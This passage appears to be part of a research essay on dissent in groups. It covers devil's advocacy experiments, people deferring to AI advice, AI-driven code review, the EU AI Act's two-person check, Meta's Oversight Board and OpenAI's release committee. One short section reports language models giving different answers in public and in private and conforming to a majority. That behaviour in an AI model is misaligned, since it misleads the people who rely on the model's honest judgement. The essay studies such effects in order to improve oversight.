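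Devil's advocacy does some good. In *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) found that groups with a devil's advocate produced better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, though the consensus groups were happier with the process and more willing to work together again. Schwenk (1990) pooled many experiments in *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* and found that devil's advocacy worked better than relying on an expert's advice alone.

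These comparisons don't show whether an appointed critic is as useful as a member who really disagrees. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested this by keeping the arguments the same and varying whether the person making them was sincere. In the study reported in *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent* (Nemeth, Connell and colleagues, 2001), people discussed how much compensation to award for an injury. A sincere dissenter led the others to consider more sides of the case, while a devil's advocate tended to make them think of more reasons for the view they already held.

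A second experiment, *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), tested whether it mattered if the group knew the advocate's real opinion. In one version they didn't know it, in another they knew she disagreed with what she was arguing, and in a third they knew she believed it. A sincere dissenter who had not been assigned the role stimulated the others' thinking more than any of the three advocates. Being assigned the role seems to have weakened the advocate's influence even when the group knew she meant what she said.

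One likely reason is that a voluntary objection is evidence in itself. Suppose one plan in five has a serious flaw. A member who finds objecting unpleasant objects to 60% of flawed plans and 10% of sound ones. Of 100 plans, she objects to 12 that are flawed and 8 that are sound, so her objection raises the chance of a flaw from 20% to 60% before she gives any reasons. A devil's advocate objects to all 100, so her objection alone is not evidence of a flaw, and her colleagues learn something only if they take her arguments seriously.

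The same arithmetic applies to any reform that makes dissent easier. If the member in the example now objects to 90% of flawed plans and 30% of sound ones, she catches 18 of the 20 flawed plans instead of 12. But each objection is weaker evidence of a flaw, since only 43% of them now concern a real one. Her colleagues should still prefer this if missing a flaw does much more harm than checking a sound plan, as it does in a shuttle launch. The group will lose the benefit, though, if it gets tired of reading objections that are more often wrong.

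The experiments used short discussions among people with no history together, and nobody's job depended on the result. An engineer who works with the same managers for years might be so reluctant to object that having an appointed critic would be better than hearing no objections. A group can give the critic's role to an AI system, which has no goodwill to lose, though people may discount its objections for the same reason.

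Real disagreement is easier to find before members know what the others think. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making*, asked managers and other employees for individual decisions, then put them in groups that either agreed or disagreed. Groups that agreed mostly looked for information that supported their choice. Appointing a devil's advocate reduced this bias, but including a member who had originally chosen differently reduced it more. This suggests that an organisation setting up an AI review panel could ask candidates for their private views on a few sample cases and avoid choosing only people who gave the same answers.

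## Experiments in which groups review AI advice

In recent experiments, people often gave up right answers for an AI system's wrong ones, even when they would have faced no penalty for rejecting the advice. If people went along with others mainly to avoid the consequences of dissent, such as losing a colleague's goodwill, they should find AI advice easy to reject, because an AI system can't resent them for disagreeing.

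### One person with several AI advisers

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked 348 online workers to make 50 yes-or-no predictions each. Some predicted whether an American in the 1990s earned more than $50,000 a year, others whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and others whether a person on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. For each prediction, workers recorded an answer, read the AI advice and then gave a final answer. The advice came from decision trees, a type of small statistical model, and a language model wrote the explanations. Each tree was right in exactly 35 of the 50 cases. All the workers worked alone and received the same pay.

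In the first study, 260 of the workers had one, three or five advisers. Before seeing any advice, they were right 64% of the time. On the income task, final accuracy was 70.6% with one adviser and 73.7% with three. On the dating task, median accuracy was 64% with one adviser and 68% with three. The number of advisers made no significant difference to predictions about reoffending, and five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task. Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that small panels work best. But each task had only about 30 people for each panel size, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from the fourth and fifth advisers.

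Whether the advisers agreed mattered much more. The table covers cases where a worker had three advisers and the worker's first answer differed from the majority's.

| Task | Switched to a right majority: all agreed | Switched to a right majority: one dissented | Switched to a wrong majority: all agreed | Switched to a wrong majority: one dissented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 79% | 40% |
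| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 58% | 25% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 68% | 35% |

People gave up their right answers about half as often when one adviser dissented as when the advisers were unanimous, but they also rejected good advice more often. After an initial disagreement, their final answers were right 53% to 57% of the time when the advisers were unanimous and 47% to 51% when they split. Choosing at random between their own answer and the majority's would have been about as accurate.

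In panels of five, a single dissenter cut switching from 67% to 38% on reoffending and from 65% to 42% on dating. The fall on income, from 88% to 74%, could be due to chance. But there is no clear evidence that people kept more of their right answers as a result. A lone dissenter weakens the majority's influence, which helps only when the majority is wrong. On reoffending, people adopted right advice only half as often when there was a dissenter, and their accuracy after an initial disagreement fell from 67% to 37%.

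The researchers didn't control when the advisers disagreed, and the advisers probably disagreed more often on harder cases. On income and dating, people were less confident in their first answers to the cases where the advisers disagreed, even before reading any advice. Lower confidence should have made them more willing to switch, but they switched less, so the difficulty of the cases probably doesn't explain the result. Showing different people the same case with and without the dissenting adviser would be a cleaner test.

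Some of this conformity was sensible. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a unanimous panel is right 93% of the time, while a two-to-one majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single adviser. But these advisers had learned from the same pool of 500 cases, so they probably shared mistakes, and their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among independent advisers.

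Few people seem to have switched because they felt pressured. The average rating of pressure from the AI was between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. Higher ratings were associated with more switching in only one of the nine combinations of task and panel size. One worker explained that "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it", which is herding rather than avoiding the cost of dissent.

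In a second study, another 88 people had three advisers with photographs, names and a conversational tone. Their accuracy and their reliance on the advice were much the same as with three plain advisers, although one person complained that "The third agent, William, felt a bit pushy." If social discomfort had caused the switching, one might expect the faces and names to have increased it. But an adviser with a photograph is still very different from a human colleague, so this is only modest evidence against a social explanation.

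### Groups that receive AI advice

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared 93 people working alone with 92 groups of two or three. For each defendant, they saw a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial tool that several US states have used, and then made their own prediction of whether the defendant would reoffend. Groups discussed each case in a chat room and couldn't move on until everyone had chosen the same answer.

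Groups followed wrong advice 68% of the time, compared with 53% for individuals. They also followed right advice more often, 76% against 63%. COMPAS was right in only about 57% of the cases, so following it more often barely changed accuracy, which was 57.8% for groups and 55.3% for individuals. (That difference could easily be chance.)

In the chat logs, some groups used the advice to settle disagreements, which may be one reason groups followed it more. One member wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine."

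As a rough calculation, suppose each group member is inclined to follow the advice as often as a person working alone, independently of the others, and that groups of three go with their majority while groups of two let COMPAS break ties. The experiment's 49 groups of three and 43 groups of two would then follow right advice 77% of the time and wrong advice 65%, close to the actual 76% and 68%. The extra reliance could therefore have come from the way groups combined their views, without anyone feeling pressure to agree. But the members all read the same few facts about a defendant, so their views were surely not independent, and the close match may be partly luck.

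By inference, a panel that reviews AI output shouldn't let that output decide its split votes, as happens when two reviewers disagree about an AI-drafted letter and the draft goes out by default.

People who know more about a task may be better at resisting wrong advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams competed in question-answering games with two AI advisers. When both advisers gave the same right answer, teams with a wrong answer switched to it 82% of the time, compared with an average of 68%. When both gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a right answer a little over 10% of the time, which is more than usual for these teams but far below the 58% to 79% in the table above. Unlike someone guessing a stranger's income from seven facts, a team that knows the answer to a quiz question has a good reason to ignore the advisers.

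The same teams failed to adopt the right advice 64.5% of the time when one of their two AI advisers confirmed their wrong answer. Like the dissenting adviser in Tsuchiya and Baba's study, the confirming adviser helped people keep their answer whether it was right or wrong.

### AI systems as critics

If groups rely too much on AI advice, another AI system could argue against it. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 350 people in 120 groups, who again predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Members first answered alone, then saw an AI prediction, discussed it and voted. The researchers deliberately trained the predicting system on biased data, so it was right in only 37.5% of the cases involving Black defendants with few earlier offences, and in 62.5% of the others.

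Some groups had no critic, and the others had one of four versions of a critic built on the language model GPT-3.5. The critic opposed either the AI prediction or the group's initial majority, and it either asked three questions at the start or joined in throughout.

Only the critic that argued with the AI prediction throughout significantly raised accuracy, by at most about seven percentage points. The result only just reached significance (p = 0.047), and with four versions of the critic to test, there was up to about a one in five chance that at least one would reach significance by luck. None of the critics significantly reduced how often groups followed wrong advice. Groups with the most successful critic had the highest accuracy in the experiment, but they rated their teammates' information as less useful than groups without a critic did.

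A later system that combined criticism with other help had a larger effect. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three a hiring task. Each member held some facts about the candidates that the others couldn't see, so the group had to pool these facts to find the best candidate. In two thirds of the groups, a newer model, GPT-5, followed the chat, summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and suggested an alternative when the group agreed too quickly. It was not told which candidate was best, and it gave no recommendation for the group to review.

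Without this help, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) agreed on the best candidate. With it, 26 of 46 did (56.5%), whether the model wrote to the whole group or privately to each member. A group counted as right, and earned its bonus, only if all three members chose the best candidate. Groups with the model's help were much more likely to vote unanimously, so some of the gain may have come from persuading a lone dissenter to join a majority that was already right. When the model wrote to everyone, groups revealed an average of 2.3 of the private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 without help. The experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from the devil's advocate, because every helped group could receive all three kinds of message.

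#### Hiding who objected

An AI system could also protect a real dissenter by passing on her objection as its own. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, with 96 people in 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors would decide whether the junior received a bonus, and the instructions steered the junior towards a bolder choice than the seniors'. The tasks had no right answer, so the study measured how people felt about the discussion rather than the accuracy of their decisions.

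Every group had one discussion without AI and one with it. In half the groups, the AI raised its own counterarguments. In the other half, the junior could also privately send the AI objections, which it reworded and presented to the seniors as its own.

The system's own counterarguments raised juniors' satisfaction with the process from 3.8 to 4.9 on a seven-point scale. One junior said the counterarguments made her feel less alone in disagreeing. With the private channel, satisfaction was 2.9. Juniors also felt less safe, rating their safety at 3.2 on the same scale, compared with 4.3 without AI.

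The seniors' comments help explain why hiding who wrote the objection backfired. One said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." If the seniors had known that the objection came from a colleague who had something to lose, they would have understood that she was seriously worried, but they took it for another automatic counterargument. The junior avoided the risk of objecting but lost her influence, and she had to watch the others dismiss her argument and couldn't say it was hers. The system also posted only after every eight messages, so her point could arrive too late. Only 12 juniors used each version, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

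Giving an AI system a vote doesn't guarantee it influence either. In *Competent but Rigid*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023) had ten pairs of English teachers rank student essays with an AI system as an equal committee member. The teachers valued its opinion but gave it a secondary role because it couldn't follow the discussion or build on what they said. Current models are much better at conversation, so this obstacle may be gone.

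### Answering before seeing the advice

Everyone in Tsuchiya and Baba's study answered before seeing any advice, and many still gave up right answers. The groups in the 2024 devil's advocate study did the same. So writing down an answer isn't enough to make people keep it. But neither experiment included people who saw the advice first, so answering first may still have reduced the number who switched. The devil's advocate study cites work by Buçinca and colleagues in which making people think harder about AI advice reduced their reliance on wrong recommendations.

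A stricter approach is never to show people the AI's answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 questions where an AI model had low confidence, which is when human help should matter most. Some people saw the model's two best candidate answers. They did much better than unassisted people when the model was right but no better when it was wrong, and they adopted its wrong answers more than half the time. Others answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answers. Their accuracy was close to that of unassisted people whether the model was right or wrong. Hiding the answers seems to have kept people from adopting the model's mistakes, but it also kept them from benefiting when the model was right.

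Recording people's answers before they see advice shows how the advice changes their judgement, while still letting them use it. Tsuchiya and Baba could tell that unanimous advisers led people to abandon right answers about income 79% of the time only because they had recorded the first answers. An agency could do the same, though this is an inference. Its reviewers would privately record a decision on each case before seeing the AI's draft, and the agency would later check a sample of the cases where they changed their minds. If most of the changes were mistakes, the agency would know that the drafts were misleading its reviewers. If all three reviewers of a case had privately reached the opposite conclusion from the draft, the chair could ask why before anyone approved it.

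### Panels made only of language models

Language models allow a stricter test of the idea that people conform because of the costs of dissent. A model has no caseload, career or friendships to protect, so if it changes its answer to match the majority, something else must explain the change. The model may treat the other answers as evidence. It may also have learned to agree, since its training data includes human writing and developers often train models further on what people approve of.

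In the experiments by Mansuri and colleagues, one model gave different answers in public and in private. In a person, that gap would look like fear of the cost of dissent, but a model can evidently behave the same way without that cost, perhaps because of its training. Banning the other three models from going along with the group did not help them, which is what we would expect if they went along only when the group had changed their private answers.

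A model that switches to a majority's wrong answer may still be reasoning well. Suppose it is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and two other models with the same accuracy both give the opposite answer. If all three make independent errors, the first model's answer now has only a 20% chance of being right, so it should switch. If the other two always make the same mistakes as each other, they count as one adviser, so the first model's answer has a 50% chance of being right and the model has no reason to switch.

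Real models share mistakes. If one of Kohli's nine models treated the other eight as independent sources, it would defer to them much too readily. A person who asks several chatbots and is reassured when they agree makes a similar error.

Kohli's nine models answered separately, so conformity can't explain the questions they all got wrong. A secret ballot or a promise of no retaliation wouldn't have helped with those questions, because none of the models had the right answer. A reviewer with different evidence might have helped, such as someone who calls the applicant instead of rereading the same file.

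### When cheaper dissent helps

Making dissent easier brings out mistaken objections as well as sound ones. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on how to present AI advice, people overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials. They rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so overriding introduced more than twice as many errors as it corrected.

The way the researchers presented the advice changed how often people objected but did not make them better at choosing when to object. With one interface, people rejected 35.4% of wrong recommendations and 22.6% of right ones. With another, they rejected 43.8% and 32.2%. If an AI system is right in 75 of 100 cases, people using the second interface would catch about two more of its mistakes and reject about seven more of its right answers than people using the first. The second interface is therefore better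 only if missing a mistake is more than about three and a half times as bad as rejecting a right answer.

Encouraging more objections may well be worthwhile for the benefit letter, because holding back a correct refusal delays it by a few days and requires a second look, while sending a wrong one may leave someone without money for food. Where the two mistakes are equally bad, an organisation would do better to improve its reviewers' judgement than to encourage more objections.

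One way to do that is to give reviewers something definite to check. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people reviewing default judgments, the rulings a court can make when a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit. They checked each legal requirement separately, with a recommendation from an AI assistant. They followed some wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and generally did better with the assistant than either people or the assistant did alone. A reviewer can look for a missing document in a court file, but nothing in a defendant's profile can confirm whether he will reoffend.

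### From groups of strangers to standing committees

Most of these groups consisted of strangers who met once, in a text chat. Chiang and colleagues used animal avatars to conceal members' identities. People in such groups have little goodwill to lose, so the experiments probably understate the costs of dissent in a committee that meets every week. The bonuses were also small, at 40 cents per correct decision in both reoffending studies and $1.50 each in the hiring study.

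Other differences work the opposite way. A standing committee usually knows its subject, and the quiz teams' results suggest that knowledge helps people resist wrong advice. A committee can also learn from thousands of cases where a system tends to fail, while the groups predicting reoffending had only eight or nine practice cases with feedback. However, committee members may become so used to good advice that they stop checking it, and a single-session experiment can't show whether this happens.

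Lee and colleagues came closest to workplace conditions by giving seniors power over a junior's pay. But the junior knew that the relationship would end within two hours, and everyone received the same payment in the end. An employee who annoys her manager has to keep working with him, so an AI system that makes a junior feel less alone in one chat might do little for her. Colleagues might also learn to ignore an AI critic that objects to everything. In the 2024 study, the critic sometimes repeated itself, and one member was already suggesting that the group leave it to itself ("Let the devil dance by its own").

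People who worked alone and had nothing to lose tended to treat agreement among AI systems as evidence, so members of standing committees seem likely to do the same. The tendency could be much stronger or weaker in committees, since its size varied so much between guessing incomes and answering quiz questions.

There is still little field evidence from real teams. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in which an algorithm helped child protection teams, and the researchers think deciding together may have contributed to its success. They could not directly compare teams with people deciding alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether Chiang and colleagues' finding that groups follow wrong advice more often than individuals holds among colleagues who know each other and their work.

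## Review of individual AI outputs: code approval, the EU two-person rule and Meta's Oversight Board

Software companies can supply some of the missing field evidence because their code review systems record approvals and comments. One company's records cover two years in which AI roughly doubled the number of code changes per reviewer, and they allow a rough test of the court studies' predictions for output review.

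### What a heavier workload should do

Evidence from the courts suggests that reviewers with more AI outputs to check will object to a smaller share of them, even if the outputs are no better. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 draft letters a month, of which ten are wrong. She notices eight of these and has time to write memos about six. The agency then doubles her queue to 200 letters. At the same error rate, 20 are wrong and she notices 16, but she still has time for only six memos. Her objection rate falls from 6% to 3%, while the number of wrong letters she doesn't object to rises from four to 14. A manager who sees only the objection rate might conclude that the AI system has become twice as accurate.

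A fixed number of memos is an extreme assumption. When the caseload in the US appeals courts doubles, the dissent rate falls by between almost nothing and about 40%, depending on the estimate.

### Code approval at a company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company measured progress by the number of *pull requests* (proposed code changes) that it *merged* (accepted).

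The average active developer proposed 21 changes a month in early 2025 and 44 by April 2026. The company was producing 3.1 times as many changes with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number of changes per reviewer had roughly doubled. The table shows how review changed.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
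| Changes that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Changes that the company merged | 91% | 85% |
| Median size of a change | 35 lines | 61 lines |

Written comments are the closest thing to objections in these figures, though many are surely questions or suggestions. Part of the fall in comments came from changes that no person looked at. Among changes that a person reviewed, the share with a comment fell from about 44% to 31%, a drop of roughly 30%. A rough calculation from the same figures suggests that each reviewer was handling about 60% more of these changes than before. The highest court estimate would imply a drop of about 28% for that increase. The close match is probably a coincidence, since a comment can take a minute and a dissent takes days.

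The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers might behave this way if they had a fixed amount of time for careful review and a growing workload.

The comparison has the same weakness as the one between courts, because extra changes that needed no comment would lower the rate even if reviewers were as frank as ever. But the extra changes at this company don't look easy. They were larger on average, and new features and bug fixes grew faster than changes overall, so the figures are somewhat better evidence than the court regressions.

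The AI review tools are harder to rule out as an explanation. They spread through the company while the workload was growing, and a human reviewer has less to add if a tool has already flagged a missing test. Reviewers may also have become more selective. In one regression by He and colleagues, the average number of human comments per change rose after June 2025, although fewer changes had a reviewer's comment. Longer discussions of fewer changes would produce that pattern, and might be a sensible use of scarce time.

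The target may have made objecting more awkward. A reviewer who held up a colleague's change was now delaying something that counted towards the company's target, and spending time she could have used to add to her own total. She earned no credit for reviewing carefully. This is an inference from how the company set the target, because the researchers did not ask reviewers why they kept quiet.

#### Review time and rejections

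Reviewers do not seem to have scrutinised AI-written code less than other code. He and colleagues compared changes that the company had labelled as AI-written with other changes by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. After June 2025, the AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to final decision. They were just as likely to have a human reviewer and went through no more rounds of revision.

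Careful review also became slower across the company. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of merged changes with a written comment took more than about 63 hours. That figure peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The wait across all changes came back down, but only because fewer of them went through careful review. Late in the period, the company began to merge some changes with AI review and automatic approval, without requiring a colleague to agree.

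The share of changes that the company did not merge rose from 9% to 15%. Reviewers may have been rejecting more, which would contradict the prediction, but developers also abandon their own changes, and probably do so more often when an AI tool can produce another attempt in minutes. The researchers describe the merge rate as essentially flat and warn that it is a poor measure of quality once review has become lenient or automated.

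#### Did more faults get through?

The share of the company's code changes that *reverted*, or undid, an earlier change fell slightly. It should have risen if overworked reviewers were letting faulty code pass. This is some evidence that the missing comments would not have prevented many serious faults, or that the AI tools caught those faults instead.

But reverts have the same problem as dissents. Somebody has to notice the fault, trace it to a particular change and undo a colleague's work, and a busy team may prefer to patch the fault and move on. Bug fixes per developer did grow 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all changes. The researchers couldn't tell whether the bugs were old or came from the new AI-written code, but they found that in the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. They conclude that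 there was no sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that their measures miss many defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain.

The study supports the prediction that people comment on a smaller share of outputs as their workload grows, but it can't show how much of the fall was due to workload rather than to the AI tools. The stable revert rate weakens the case that the drop in comments did much harm, but it doesn't count against the prediction, which is about how often people object and assumes that quality stays the same. The evidence all comes from one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools.

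#### Handing review to AI

An AI reviewer doesn't risk annoying colleagues or running out of time, so it can object to any number of changes. But several AI reviewers may behave like a single reviewer. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of scientific papers, with 45 scientists judging the results. Two human reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 3.4% of the time, while two AI reviewers did so 20.9% of the time, about six times as often.

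The AI reviewers were still useful. Of the points they raised and the humans did not, 81.8% were correct. An AI reviewer and a human one overlapped only 5.1% of the time, so replacing one member of a human panel with an AI barely reduced the variety of criticism. Three AI reviewers together looked at 83% of the parts of a paper that a human panel had picked out, but made only about 46% of the panel's specific criticisms. Assuming code review is similar, the company would gain most by adding AI reviewers to human ones. It did some of that, but it also let the share of changes with any human review fall by 21 percentage points.

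He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output, and decide in advance which changes can skip human review. The study did not test these proposals.

### The EU's two-person rule

The European Union's AI Act sets a minimum number of human reviewers for one kind of AI output, *remote biometric identification*. This means identifying people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 17* reproduces the definition from the Act's preamble.

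Under Article 14(5), an organisation may act on a match only after at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it, and both must have the competence, training and authority to do so (European Commission, *Article 14*).

Systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum are exempt from the rule, but only where a second check is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. The exemption matters because a false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

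The definition also leaves out some facial recognition systems. For example, the European Commission does not consider a camera used to spot banned fans at a stadium entrance to be remote identification, because people actively step in front of it to get in. A fan whom the system mistakes for someone else therefore has no right under this article to have a second person check the match. Searching a database of internet photographs for a face from a security camera does count as remote identification.

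The European Union postponed the rule to 2 December 2027 in a 2026 amendment, so nobody has to follow it yet. Systems already on the market by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

#### What "separately" leaves open

Article 14(5) does not specify whether the second person may see the first person's answer. On one reading, each person must do her own check, so two people can't simply sign off together, but the second may know that the first has already confirmed the match. On a stricter reading, neither may know the other's answer until both have recorded one. The rest of Article 14 somewhat supports the stricter reading, because it calls for human overseers to be able to remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on AI. Knowing that a colleague had approved the match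 would give the second person another reason to accept it.

The choice could greatly affect how often the organisation acts on a false match. Suppose the system proposes one and each person, judging alone, has an 80% chance of noticing the error. The table shows how often the organisation would still act on it under different procedures, if the two people's mistakes are otherwise independent.

| Procedure | Organisation acts on the false match |
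|---|---|
| Two people judge alone and both must confirm | 4% |
| Two people judge alone, and a third decides if they disagree | 10% |
| The second person sees the first answer and copies it half the time | 12% |
| The second person always copies the first | 20% |

The table includes the tie-breaker because the article requires at least two confirmations but doesn't state that one rejection is final. An organisation could perhaps show a match to a third person after a disagreement and act once it had two confirmations. That would more than double the risk from two people judging alone, and the person who objected would learn that her objection only sent the match to somebody else. No court has been able to rule on this reading because the article doesn't yet apply.

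Even the 4% is probably too low. A face-recognition system picks out people who look like the person it is searching for, so a false match that fools one checker may well fool the other. Both checkers also know the system's conclusion, and in experiments many people gave up right answers after seeing AI advice. An organisation could instead show each checker several similar faces without revealing which one the system chose. This would make the check more independent but slower.

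#### What each person has to write

Article 14(5) does not require written reasons for confirming or rejecting a match. Recital 73 in the Act's preamble suggests that it could be enough for the system to record the separate checks automatically in its logs. The recital also allows one of the two people to be the system's operator. Article 12 requires the logs to identify the people who did the checking.

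The law requires no more work to reject a match than to confirm one, and the organisation can't act if a checker doesn't respond. Both features should make it easier to reject a match. But the organisation can add its own rules, and if it asks for a memo with every rejection, rejecting becomes more work than confirming. The second checker may also be junior to the first, and the logs will show who disagreed with whom.

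Technical standards might eventually settle some of this. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), refers companies in its human oversight guide to a European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight that was still in development. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk AI, on quality management. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) identifies a more basic difficulty, the lack of a clear standard for when human oversight counts as effective. An inspector could easily confirm that two names appear in a log, but would find it much harder to establish whether the second person had looked at the photographs.

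### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board reviews far fewer decisions than a software team or a face-recognition desk, and it has much more detailed rules about disagreement. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up the Board to rule on whether particular posts should stay up. Some of the decisions it reviews began with Meta's software and others with human moderators. Its rulings on individual posts bind the company.

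According to the bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025), a standard case goes to a five-member panel. Members are assigned at random from those who are available and eligible, but at least one must come from the region that the post mainly affects. The panel meets in private. Every member must take part and vote, so a member who is unsure can't abstain. The panel then drafts a decision, which the whole Board reviews. A majority of the Board can send the case to a new panel.

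The Board's membership is public, but which five members decided a case is not. The bylaws give the members' safety as the reason. In a 2020 call with reporters, Facebook gave a related reason for explaining the Board's procedures in such detail (*Oversight Board for Content Decisions*, 2020). It expected people to disagree strongly with individual members' views, and wanted structures that would "transcend any individual member".

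#### One text for everybody

Dissenting members of Meta's Oversight Board don't write their own opinions as dissenting judges do. Under the Board's *Rulebook for Case Review and Policy Guidance* (2024), panels should aim for consensus but may decide by majority if they can't reach it. The presiding member, a rotating role, drafts the decision or asks another member to do so, and staff can help. If the panel hasn't reached consensus, the decision must include any dissenting views. Members may not issue their own statements about a case.

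In its 2021 decision on Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook, Meta's Oversight Board reported that a minority of its members wanted suspended users to admit wrongdoing before they could return, but it didn't name those members.

These rules make dissent easier. A member doesn't have to spend days writing a separate opinion, and angry users or governments can't single her out for her vote. Her position is also fairly safe. Under the bylaws, the Board's managers automatically approve a further term for members who have fulfilled their contracts and want to stay, up to a limit of nine years. Other members can vote to remove her only for breaking the code of conduct.

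Anonymity does not help the dissenter's relations with the other four members, who know how she voted. The shared text may even add strain, because the drafter has to explain a view he might think is wrong, and she depends on him to explain it well. She has some protection because the rulebook requires all five members to approve the draft, including those who voted against the result. If the draft reduces her argument to a weak sentence, she can ask for changes before she approves it.

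A panel member who is outvoted four to one may also find allies outside the panel. The whole Board sees the draft, so she might still persuade a majority of the Board to send the case back. This resembles the threat of rehearing on the US appeals courts, and the panel's majority might soften the decision to avoid having the case sent back. This safeguard is missing from urgent cases and from *summary decisions*, which deal with mistakes that Meta has already corrected, because the full Board doesn't vote on them.

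#### What readers lose

Anonymity also removes some of the rewards of dissent. A member can't build a public reputation as a champion of free speech by dissenting, so she has little reason to object just to impress the public. But readers also can't give more weight to the views of a member who knows the region well, or check whether a member applies the same principle across cases.

Researchers lose even more, because the Oversight Board publishes dissenting views but not who sat on the panel. The estimates for the Swiss asylum court depended on knowing which judges had sat on each case. If a third of the Board's decisions mentioned a minority, an outsider couldn't tell whether one member dissented constantly or every member dissented occasionally. The Board could give researchers a dataset that identifies members only by code number. It would have to remove some details or delay their release,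 since a dissenter from a small region might be easy to recognise.

A count of split decisions would give a partial measure of disagreement, but the bylaws don't require the Board's annual report to include one, so anyone who wants the figure has to count them from the published decisions. The count would understate disagreement because panels aim for consensus. The rules are even looser for general advice on Meta's policies, where the drafter need only "aim to reflect" significant minority views.

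#### Decisions that software made

In one of its early cases, in January 2021, Meta's Oversight Board ruled on an Instagram post from Brazil about breast cancer symptoms, which the company's software had removed as nudity although the rules allowed it. The Board recommended that the company tell users when software had removed their posts and let them appeal to a person. But in a December 2023 case about a video from a hospital in Gaza, the Board found that software had both removed the post and rejected the user's appeal.

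A 2022 case shows that an appeal to a person isn't enough either. A human moderator had wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank of forbidden images, and Meta's software then removed posts that matched it. Human reviewers upheld 98% of the 215 users' appeals, one at a time, but the cartoon stayed in the bank until the Board took the case. The Board recommended that Meta re-examine any image in the bank when many users successfully appeal removals based on it. This is an inference, but an agency could likewise look for a common fault in its AI-drafted letters whenever reviewers or applicants keep winning the same objection.

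## Committees that approve the release of AI models

Outsiders know less about release committees than about Meta's Oversight Board, which publishes its decisions. Much of the public information comes from *frontier safety frameworks*, in which developers describe the tests and safeguards they require for their most advanced models. Anthropic published the first in 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. OpenAI's framework describes its release committee in enough detail to compare it with a court.

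### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reviews new models for three dangers: that they might help people make biological or chemical weapons, help people carry out cyberattacks, or speed up AI research beyond anyone's control. SAG considers only *severe harm*, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

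Staff first run automated tests and send SAG a report on what the model can do. If the results stay below preset levels, SAG may conclude that nothing more is needed. It can also ask for a "deep dive", such as laboratory studies or testing by outside experts. If the model has a dangerous capability, SAG also gets a report on the planned safeguards. It can then recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or recommend stronger safeguards or different release conditions.

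OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them. When OpenAI made the committee independent in 2024, Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board* that the committee could also delay a launch over safety concerns.

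OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't mention a vote by the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). SAG's chair makes any final decision the group needs, so the chair could in principle send a recommendation that most members oppose. OpenAI promises to document SAG's decision and reasoning, but not whether any member disagreed. Employees can ask for a summary of the recommendation. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for releasing the model, but not SAG's recommendation. Without the recommendation, outsiders can't tell whether the chief executive followed it.

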